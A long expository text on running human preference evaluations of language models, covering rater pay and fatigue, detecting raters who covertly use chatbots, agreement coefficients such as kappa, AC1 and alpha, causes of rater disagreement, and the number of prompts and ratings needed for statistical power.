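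Whether to exclude a judgment from the analysis is also a separate decision from whether to pay for it. A rater who spent four hours on the work but misread an unclear rule should still be paid for that time.

### Time, pay and fatigue

Tired raters skim, as some of Popp and colleagues' participants did. The team could split each rater's 50 items into four or five sessions with breaks, then compare their mistakes on the check items at the start and end of each session. If they make more at the end, the sessions are too long.

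A tight time limit can change what raters measure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes a Bloomberg report on the people who reviewed responses from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, allegedly for as little as $14 an hour. A passage from the Bloomberg report, quoted on OSNews, describes deadlines as short as three minutes and raters without specific expertise judging answers about medication doses and state laws. In three minutes, a rater can decide whether advice about a dose sounds trustworthy but can rarely check whether it is right. The resulting scores would favor confident writing, even if raters were told to judge accuracy.

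Paying per item creates a similar pressure. At 75 cents per comparison, a rater who takes the expected three minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who reads carefully and takes six minutes earns $7.50. Paying by the hour avoids this, though the team then needs some check for raters who leave the page open without working. The vaccination researchers set a rate of $12 an hour and raised the payment when the work took longer than they had estimated.

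Some of Google's more recent raters have also complained about their treatment. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told The Christian Science Monitor that the company didn't treat them as respected professionals. Fortune (2025) reported on a labor complaint that accuses GlobalLogic of silencing workers. A task lead on a team of "super-raters" said the company introduced a policy for its online social spaces after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions.

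These are allegations by workers in a dispute, and the articles don't measure whether poor conditions made the ratings worse. But they could have, because raters are often the first to notice that two rules in a guideline contradict each other, and people who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about it. The team should give raters paid time to ask questions and report problems, and should respond to them.

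### Covert use of AI

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit whatever it recommends. Unlike with AI help that the team provides openly, the team doesn't know which judgments this affected. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI this way. One contractor, who shared what they presented as a termination letter, said they had felt no joy in the work and "needed a little boost". Another said people used AI "all the time". The contractors were anonymous, and nobody gave a count. Mercor, which employed two of them, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

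Votes copied from an LLM judge do more damage than careless ones because they consistently favor the same model. Suppose A and B are equally good, but 20% of the votes are copied from a judge that prefers B 70% of the time. B's win rate is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50%, or 54%. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they copy at the same rate. The votes also become unreliable for checking that judge. If it agrees with people 66% of the time, it will appear to agree 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 73% of the time.

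Cox also spoke to someone who had rated for various AI companies, either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. A few such votes don't move the result much. If B's true win rate is 60% and 5% of the votes are random, its measured win rate is 59.5%, or 59% if those votes are deliberately reversed. Check items will catch many of these people, but a saboteur who recognizes a check item can answer it correctly.

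The best recent measurements of covert use come from surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they copied, pasted and typed. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, yet the two platforms gave very different results:

| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected of using AI |
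|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The researchers could not independently confirm who had used AI, and the last row relies on a different method from the others. The 8% on Prolific is only four people, so the drop to zero after a polite request could be chance. Other studies they cite put AI use at about 21% to 46%, depending on the task and how it was measured.

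These studies all involved written answers, but raters mostly click buttons, and none of the studies measured how often people let a chatbot choose for them. One of Xu and Malkin's results suggests this may be less common than using AI to write text. Suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used AI to write their answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much attention. So if a rater's written reason looks AI-generated, the vote next to it could have come from a chatbot or from a careless click.

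### Detecting it

Researchers often rely on signs of AI use that don't work well. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI use in their data, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. According to Cox, the reviewers who check OpenAI's contractors also look for fast completion. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a rule against fast workers would have missed most of the suspected AI users. Very fast work is still a good reason to suspect carelessness.

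Mouse clicks didn't help, since both groups clicked about 70 times. Counting how often people left the survey page classified 80% of them correctly, but 77% of participants weren't suspects, so a rule that flagged nobody would have done almost as well. Raters also have honest reasons to leave the page, such as looking up a deadline.

Language models can easily pass attention checks such as "select disagree". Asking people directly worked only in part. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of participants admitted to using AI, but none did on Prolific, including those the researchers suspected. Programs that claim to detect AI-written text have repeatedly proved unreliable, and a rater's one-line reason gives them very little text to analyze. OpenAI's contractors have instructions not to use them. Experienced readers do better, but Xu and Malkin's two readers didn't always agree with each other or with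 the copy-and-paste records.

Those records were the most useful evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every written question. One person's pasted text still contained the words "Ask ChatGPT" from a button on the chatbot's page. Together with participants' own admissions, these rules identified everyone the researchers had suspected after checking the data by hand. But the researchers had worked out the rules from the same data, so this match is weaker evidence for the rules than a match on new data would be.

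The rules also need changing for pairwise comparisons, where a rater might copy both responses into a chatbot and paste nothing back. The rating page can record when someone copies an entire response, while ignoring short phrases that a rater might want to look up. The team should tell raters about this beforehand, as Xu and Malkin did. The page still won't detect someone who photographs the screen with a phone.

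Disabling copy and paste isn't a good alternative. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% sent no typing records, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked copying and pasting.

Open-ended questions with many possible answers gave a better hint of AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the others did. A rater may sincerely want to meet Turing, so an answer like this is only a reason to check the rest of their work.

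Of the 44 researchers who had seen workers use AI, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. The signals of AI use are unreliable, so some of those workers were probably innocent. The team can set a rule in advance, such as excluding anyone who copied whole responses on more than a fifth of their items, and apply it to every rater regardless of which model they preferred. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. Doing the same would cost the team little, and an honest rater would not lose a day's wages to a false alarm.

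## Measuring and interpreting agreement between raters

After excluding the judgments that break its rules, the team can measure how often the remaining ones agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With three raters per item, it is the share of rater pairs that match. All three pairs match when everyone agrees, and one of the three matches when the raters split 2-1. If all three raters make the same choice on 110 of the team's 200 prompts and split 2-1 on the other 90, raw agreement is (110 + 90/3) / 200, or 70%.

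Since two raters tossing coins would already match on half the items, an agreement coefficient corrects for chance:

coefficient = (Ao - Ae) / (1 - Ae)

Ao is the raw agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. If chance agreement is 50%, the team's raw agreement of 70% gives a coefficient of 0.4.

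### Kappa, AC1 and alpha

The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own habits. If one rater flags a share p1 of the responses and the other flags p2, then

Ae = p1 × p2 + (1 - p1) × (1 - p2)

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some items, and that they guess less when one answer dominates. With p as the average of the two flag rates,

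Ae = 2p(1 - p)

With more categories, Ae is the sum of p(1 - p) over all of them, divided by the number of categories minus one.

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 - Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole annotation pass.

| Coefficient | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered scales |
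|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Leaves out items that either rater skipped | Weighted kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, who can differ from item to item | Uses every item with at least two ratings | Alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Its general form allows for them | AC2, the weighted version |

On an ordered scale, ratings of 5 and 6 disagree much less than ratings of 1 and 7, so the analyst should give larger gaps more weight. Quadratic weights use the square of the gap, so a gap of six points counts 36 times as much as a gap of one. "A is better", "equal" and "B is better" also form an ordered scale, because "equal" is closer to each of the other two answers than they are to each other.

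Alpha suits the team because a different three of its 12 raters may judge each pair. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) used alpha for similar reasons, since its five experts gave ordered scores and could leave some blank. In that study, scores varied more from expert to expert than from item to item, so an average partly reflected which experts had filled in the form.

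### The same 92% in two tables

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for a rare fault, such as a dangerous dose, and another 100 for a common one, such as needless length. They give the same answer 92 times in each set, but the coefficients differ greatly:

| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the response | 2 | 46 |
| Neither flags it | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first rater flags it | 4 | 4 |
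| Only the second rater flags it | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement according to kappa | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement according to AC1 | 11.3% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

With the rare fault, each rater flags 6% of the responses. Under kappa, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.7%, so the observed agreement of 92% is only slightly better than chance. Under AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3%, which makes 92% look excellent.

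The low kappa reflects a real problem. The raters flagged ten responses between them and agreed on only two. Researchers often call such a low kappa a paradox and switch to AC1, as *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical answers, did for its physicians' ratings. But if each rater had flagged six responses at random, they would still have agreed about 88.7% of the time, and AC1 would have been 0.87. A team that wants to know whether its raters can spot dangerous doses would learn almost nothing from an AC1 of 0.87.

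A few items can change kappa substantially. If the raters had agreed on three flagged responses instead of two, while still flagging six each, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of whether assistants know when to set aside a user's stored preference, provides an extreme real case. Two raters checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly controlled comparisons. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. If both raters had rejected that one pair, kappa would have been 1.

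The raters also judged whether the requests in 400 situations were natural and answerable. One rater rejected three and the other rejected six different ones, which gave 97.75% agreement but a kappa of -0.010. Both raters accepted every stored preference as still valid, so kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. They also judged whether the preference should guide the answer, a question for which the benchmark's design produces a mix of yes and no judgments, and there 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the usual judgment doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions.

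The team should therefore report raw agreement, how often each rater used each category, and agreement on the rare category. Agreement on the rare category is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters. For the rare fault, this is 4 / 12, or 33%, compared with 92 / 100, or 92%, for the common one. One sentence can give readers all of this: "The raters gave the same answer for 92 of 100 responses; each flagged six, and they shared two of those flags." A named coefficient can accompany that sentence but shouldn't replace it.

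### Fixed cut-offs

A common rule of thumb is that data is usable only if the coefficient is at least 0.6. One problem with this rule, as the two tables show, is that the same raw agreement can pass or fail depending on how common the fault is and which coefficient the team picks.

The 0.6 threshold is also stricter for pairwise comparisons than it sounds. When choices split evenly between two models, reaching it requires 80% raw agreement. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, which would score about 0.46 on an even split, but their judgments still showed large differences between models.

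Merging categories can raise an agreement coefficient above an accepted threshold even though the raters were no more careful. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labeled how models responded when users disagreed with them. They agreed on 77.5% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58. One set of labels recorded what happened to the model's original claim, and much of the disagreement there was about how far the model had revised it. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa for that set was 0.67. However, the merged labels can't show whether a model maintained its claim or modified it, which may be what a developer wants to know.

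The same people can also agree well on one criterion and badly on another. Three experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had a median agreement of 0.53 on empathy but only 0.28 on fluency, though fluency sounds easier to judge. One possible reason is that most of the replies were fluent, which would have left the experts only small differences to judge. Agreement also depends on the format. Zhao and colleagues' art experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them.

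How much agreement is enough should also depend on how the ratings will be used. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single person's rating had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, but the average across raters was acceptably reliable. An engineer deciding whether to fix one response needs a reliable rating of that response, while a team comparing two models over 200 prompts can tolerate more disagreement on each prompt if it has enough prompts and ratings.

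A cut-off for agreement is easier to defend when someone has tested it for a particular use. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether an LLM judge can replace a rater, recommends human agreement of at least 0.2. In its experiments, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. This result supports the 0.2 cut-off only for that test.

### Two models of similar quality

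Agreement usually falls as two models get closer in quality, even if the raters work just as carefully. Suppose raters agree 90% of the time on pairs with a clear winner and 50% of the time on close pairs. Overall agreement is then 82% if 80% of the pairs have a clear winner, but 58% if only 20% do.

Meta saw this pattern when it evaluated its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). Three people judged each comparison on a seven-point helpfulness scale, using about 4,000 prompts. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models. It was toward the low end for Llama 2's largest chat model against ChatGPT, where Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. It was toward the high end when a smaller Llama 2 model clearly beat Falcon.

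If model B is only a modest improvement on model A, the team should expect low agreement between raters. It can check whether the raters are the problem by adding a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a complete email against one that stops halfway. If raters agree on those pairs and split on the rest, overall agreement is probably low because the models are close in quality.

### Agreement and correctness

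Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, as with the wrong tax deadline that everyone accepted without checking. Similarly, if all three raters secretly paste the responses into the same chatbot, they will agree on almost everything, and the team may mistake this for unusually careful work.

Comparing an individual rater or an LLM judge with the group doesn't solve this. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) notes that agreement measures and a newer test for replacing raters with language models both assess how well a rater or model matches the human group, not whether the group is right. To measure correctness, the team needs a reference outside the group, such as the tax office's website or the result of running the code.

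### Why raters disagree

Low agreement doesn't tell the team what to fix. A careless rater needs replacing, but an unclear rule needs rewriting, and a difference in taste may need nothing except an honest report. Each cause calls for a different test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Give the rater some of the same items again, including easy ones | The answers change even on easy items |
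| Unclear guideline | Ask raters which rule they applied, then rewrite it and try it on new items | They cite different rules, and the new wording raises agreement |
| Ambiguous prompt | Compare the raters' summaries of what the user wants, then tell everyone what the user meant | The summaries differ, and the clarification ends the dispute |
| Equally good responses | Repeat the pair with the positions swapped and ask how sure the rater is | Careful raters often switch and say they were guessing |
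| Different knowledge | Give everyone the same fact note and its source | The raters converge |
| Different values | Ask for reasons once the other tests have failed to explain the split | Each rater understands the other's reason, repeats the choice and still disagrees |

Repeating items with the same rater is a good first step in interpreting disagreement. Suppose a rater was in the minority on 20 pairs. A week later, the team shows her those pairs again, mixed with others and with the positions swapped. If she makes the same choice on 18, she has a stable view that the others don't share. If she repeats only 11, her answers on those pairs are close to random, and the team should check how she does on easy pairs before calling her careless. A rater who always clicks the left response would choose the other response on all 20.

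A rater's stable view may come from misreading a rule the same way every time rather than from a difference in values. Asking for reasons helps, but people are good at finding respectable reasons for a choice after making it. The team can test a stated reason by changing the response. If a rater says they rejected an email because it was too long, the team can halve its length without removing anything important and see whether the rater now prefers it.

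*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether disagreement comes from the raters or from the rule they apply. Raters judged the user's intent in conversations that might involve harmful requests. In a set of 392, three people disagreed about harassment in about 4% of conversations and about non-violent crime in 30%. For three language models that read the same detailed definitions, the figures were about 4% and 8%.

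The researchers read all 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models about intent. They found two kinds of systematic human mistake and thought better training would probably reduce one of them. That suggests the definitions were clearer than the human labels indicated. But language models trained on similar text can share a mistaken reading, so their agreement doesn't prove that the definitions were clear.

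Disagreement among language models can also be an inexpensive hint about which items are difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models disagreed with people mainly on the texts that divided people, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. If several models disagree on the same pairs as the team's raters, the team should examine the prompt and the guideline before blaming anyone. The disagreement doesn't show whether the prompt is ambiguous or there is a real difference in values, since either could divide the models.

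### Diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of why raters disagree about chat responses. The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in scores.

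In one study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a pair of responses counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater saw at most a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

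The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement, then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

Unclear prompts contributed to disagreement in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either. In 20% of the MultiPref pairs, both responses were refusals with different wording. This never occurred in the HelpSteer2 pairs, so the causes of disagreement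 depend heavily on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. They have good evidence for the role of preferences, but their method can't rule out error. The ten causes are all features of the prompt or the responses, so none of them would identify a rater who clicked without reading. A careless vote on a pair with one long and one short response could be classified under "length". Having the same raters judge the pairs again would have helped to separate preference from error. The three researchers who assigned the causes also disagreed with each other fairly often, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

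### DICES and PRISM

With three or four raters, it is hard to tell one odd vote from a view that many people hold. If 40% of people consider a response unsafe, three random raters will all call it safe 22% of the time. Two datasets avoid this problem by asking far more people.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behavior. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In the larger part, 60 to 70 people from the US and India rated each of 990 conversations.

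About 60% of the remaining ratings in the smaller part were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An in-house safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and other experts had checked the labels. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. The researchers had chosen a mix of safe and unsafe conversations, so these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic.

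The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels partly measure whether a conversation breaks company policy, while the crowd's ratings show what bothers people. The 34% is therefore not the crowd's error rate. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that even with this many ratings, they need better ways to distinguish sincere differences from errors and poor task design.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to judge answers to their own questions. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial topics or personal values in some of these conversations. Each opening message went to up to four models, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

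The models' ranking depended on the participants and the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did very well on controversial topics but not when participants could ask about anything. Even the model that people in the US sample chose most often came first only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

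Participants wrote their own prompts, so part of the difference between groups comes from what they asked. The researchers therefore looked at questions that many people had asked, such as whether God exists, which came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. They found that preferences still differed when the question was the same. The models are old, the answers were limited to about 50 words and all participants spoke English, so PRISM is more useful as evidence that people differ than as a guide to which model anyone would prefer today.

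More recent work suggests that average results can hide such differences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that groups of raters disagree a lot on individual items, but that small leaderboards conceal this. Two groups that each prefer B on 60 of 100 pairs produce the same win rate, yet they could disagree on as many as 80 of the pairs. Agreement also depends on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters agreed most when people had used a model to reproduce a target image, and less on two open-ended tasks.

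### Keeping the votes or settling on one answer

When raters disagree, a team can take the majority vote, keep the full distribution of answers, or adjudicate, which means having someone examine the dispute and choose one answer.

Majority vote is the usual choice because it is simple, but it discards information about how much raters disagreed. If raters split 2-1 in favor of B on all 200 prompts, B wins 100% of the comparisons by majority vote but gets 67% of the individual votes. The share of individual votes gives a much better idea of how many users might prefer A.

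Training on majority votes has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models couldn't tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. Given one of each, the models would have identified the disputed pair 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on every individual vote didn't help. The researchers' own models, designed to predict a spread of scores, reached 58% to 65%, still far from reliable. An LLM judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref's disputed pairs as on its agreed ones.

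The strongest reason to keep the distribution is that some questions are about how much opinions vary. If every rater gives one response 4 out of 7, while a second response gets 1 from half the raters and 7 from the rest, both average 4. A product team would want to treat them very differently. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests comparing distributions with measures such as the Earth Mover's Distance, which on a rating scale is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between these two responses is 3 points.

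Researchers can also use a stored distribution to answer questions that arise after the rating is finished. *SimBench* (2025), for instance, reused the larger part of DICES to test whether language models could predict how a group's answers would be distributed.

However, the distribution reflects careless votes and misread instructions as well as sincere differences, and calling all of it "diversity of opinion" can excuse a bad guideline. Some questions also have a correct answer regardless of what people think. If two raters call a dose safe and a pharmacist calls it dangerous, it would be absurd to report that 67% considered it safe. For safety-critical and other checkable matters, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends treating substantial disagreement as a warning that expert review or outside verification is needed.

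Adjudication takes expert time, but usually only for a small part of the data. With the rare fault above, the adjudicator would check the eight disputed responses and perhaps the two that both raters flagged, instead of all 100. The adjudicator should see the raters' reasons without their names or the models' names, look up the facts and write down why one answer is right. If the only explanation is "I prefer this one", the question wasn't suitable for adjudication, because the team has only replaced several people's preferences with one person's.

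Most of the questions in the team's guideline fall clearly on one side:

| Question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|
| Does the response do everything the prompt asks? | Adjudicate, after checking that raters understood the request the same way |
| Does it repeat or rely on a mistake? | Adjudicate against a source |
| Could it cause serious harm? | Send it to a specialist if even one rater flags it |
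| Does anything about its manner bother you? | Keep the distribution |
| Which response leaves the user with less to do? | Keep the distribution, and compare types of user if there are enough raters |

Questions about offensive content are harder to categorize. People differ sincerely about what is offensive, so the team should keep their ratings and check whether one group objects far more than the rest. But the company still has to decide what its assistant may say. It can set a rule in advance, such as reviewing any response that at least a fifth of raters in any group consider offensive, so that a large majority can't outvote a small group every time.

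It also helps to keep questions of fact separate from questions of opinion. DICES counts a rater's overall verdict as "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question, whether about demonstrably false claims or about taking sides on a controversial topic. An expert could settle a dispute about the false claims, but a dispute about taking sides depends on how much politics people will accept from a chatbot. The dataset includes the separate answers, so researchers can still analyze the two kinds separately.

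The team should do the same and store adjudicated answers next to the original votes. The first release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study those pairs only because the individual ratings still existed and the dataset's creators shared them.

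## How many prompts and ratings are needed

If the team drew new prompts from the same traffic and repeated its evaluation, B's win rate would change somewhat by chance. The standard error measures how far a result typically lands from the true win rate. For a share p of n independent votes, it is

standard error = sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)

Suppose B wins 55% of comparisons over 500 prompts, with one rating each. The standard error is sqrt(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50.6% to 59.4%. If the team repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. B is probably better, but its lead could be too small for users to notice or large enough to justify switching. The interval accounts only for chance, not for prompts that don't resemble real traffic or a guideline that raters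 misread.

### Power

Power is the chance that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually count a difference as detected when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance that two equal models would produce a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed.

Telling a true win rate of 55% from 50% with 80% power takes about 783 prompts, rated once each. With that many prompts, the win rate of two equal models has a standard error of 1.79 points, so the team needs a result above 50 + 1.96 × 1.79, or 53.5%. If B's true win rate is 55%, that threshold is 0.84 standard errors below it, and 80% of results land above the threshold. The general formula is

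n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × sqrt(p(1 - p)))² / (p - 0.5)²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. If B's true win rate were 55%, the team would detect its lead only 29% of the time with 200 prompts. The team would need an observed win rate of at least 56.9% to call B better, so any lead it detected would be an overestimate.

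*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 785. The paper suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using it to calculate the number of votes for the full evaluation. In its example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies 731 votes for 90% power. But the interval around that pilot result runs from 42% to 70%. About 70 votes would be enough for a true win rate of 70%, while no number would be enough at 50%. The team should instead decide what lead would justify switching and plan for that.

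Small leads are fairly common. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous responses. In six of the pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%. Detecting a typical lead among these six with 90% power would take about 500 votes. Lee stresses that failing to detect a difference in such a case doesn't show that the models are equal.

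### Ties

In the earlier example with 50 wins for B, 30 for A and 120 ties, B's win rate was 55% with ties as half-wins and 62.5% without them. The standard errors are 2.2 and 5.4 points respectively, so B's win rate is about 2.3 standard errors above 50% either way. The tie rule changes the size of the reported lead but hardly affects whether the team detects it.

The simple formula for the standard error doesn't work for half-wins, because it assumes every vote is a full win or loss. The team has to calculate the variance from the scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.0975 here instead of 0.2475. Lee reports that counting ties as half-wins raised the number of votes needed in one case from 186 to 300. That increase matches what the formula gives if the lead shrinks and the variance stays the same, so it probably overstates the number of extra votes needed. In the example above, the team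 needs about 400 prompts for 90% power under either rule, including those that end in ties.

Ties still increase the number of prompts an evaluation needs, since a tied prompt doesn't show which model is better. Lee found that visitors declared a tie in about 11% of votes for a typical pair of models and 21% for a typical closely matched pair.

### Prompt, rater and residual variance

Three votes on the same prompt tell the team less than three votes on different prompts. If B's response to one prompt is unusually good, all three raters will probably prefer it. To allow for this, the team splits the variance of a single vote into parts:

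- The prompt part reflects how much B's chance of winning differs from one prompt to another. It includes the luck of the one response each model wrote.
- The rater part reflects lasting differences between people, such as a liking for short answers that makes one rater choose B more often than others do.
- The residual part is everything else, including a rater's wavering on a close pair.

With N prompts, K ratings per prompt and R raters who share the work evenly, the variance of the win rate is

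prompt part / N + rater part / R + residual part / (N × K)

The standard error is its square root. Assume a win rate of 55%, a prompt part of 0.04, a residual part of 0.2075 and, for now, no lasting differences between raters. A prompt part of 0.04 means that B's chance of winning typically varies by about 20 points from prompt to prompt. The team can spend 1,200 votes in several ways:

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Standard error | 95% interval |
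|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1.4 points | 52.2% to 57.8% |
| 400 | 3 | 1.7 points | 51.8% to 58.2% |
| 100 | 12 | 2.4 points | 50.3% to 59.7% |

Treating the 1,200 votes on 100 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points and a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

Now suppose raters do differ lastingly, with a rater part of 0.01 taken out of the residual. One rater might choose B 45% of the time and another 65% on the same prompts. With 1,200 prompts rated once each, the standard error depends heavily on how many people share the work:

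| Raters | Prompts per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 4.7 points |
| 12 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 24 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 12 | 1.7 points |

With five raters, the error can't fall below 4.5 points however many prompts they judge, because the team has sampled only five people. Even 4.7 points may be an underestimate, since five people are too few to show how much raters vary. The team can leave out the rater part of the error only if it wants to know what these particular raters prefer. That might make sense for a permanent panel of experts, but not for raters who stand in for millions of users.

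The team can estimate all three parts from its own data. If every vote is a win or a loss, the rater and residual parts together equal half the rate at which two raters disagree on a prompt. In the running case, the raters agreed 70% of the time, so these two parts add up to half of 30%, or 0.15. B won 60% of the votes, so the total variance, ignoring ties, is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. That leaves 0.09 for the prompt part.

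To estimate the rater part of the variance, the team calculates the share of prompts on which each rater chose B. With 50 prompts per rater, chance alone would give these shares a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the actual standard deviation is 12 points, the rater part is 0.12² - 0.07², or about 0.01.

### Resampling and mixed-effects models

Real data rarely has the structure these formulas assume. Some raters judge 80 prompts and others 20, and the team may have reweighted the results to match its traffic. Resampling, also called bootstrapping, handles such data without a special formula. To resample by prompt, a program draws 200 prompts at random from the team's 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts come up more than once and others not at all. The program keeps every vote on each drawn prompt, calculates the win rate, and repeats this thousands of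 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those win rates.

This interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of raters. The program can resample raters in the same way. To account for both, it draws prompts and raters separately, then multiplies the number of times a vote's prompt was drawn by the number of times its rater was drawn to get the vote's weight. If the prompt was drawn twice and the rater three times, the vote counts six times. The resulting interval is usually a little too wide, which is safer than ignoring the raters.

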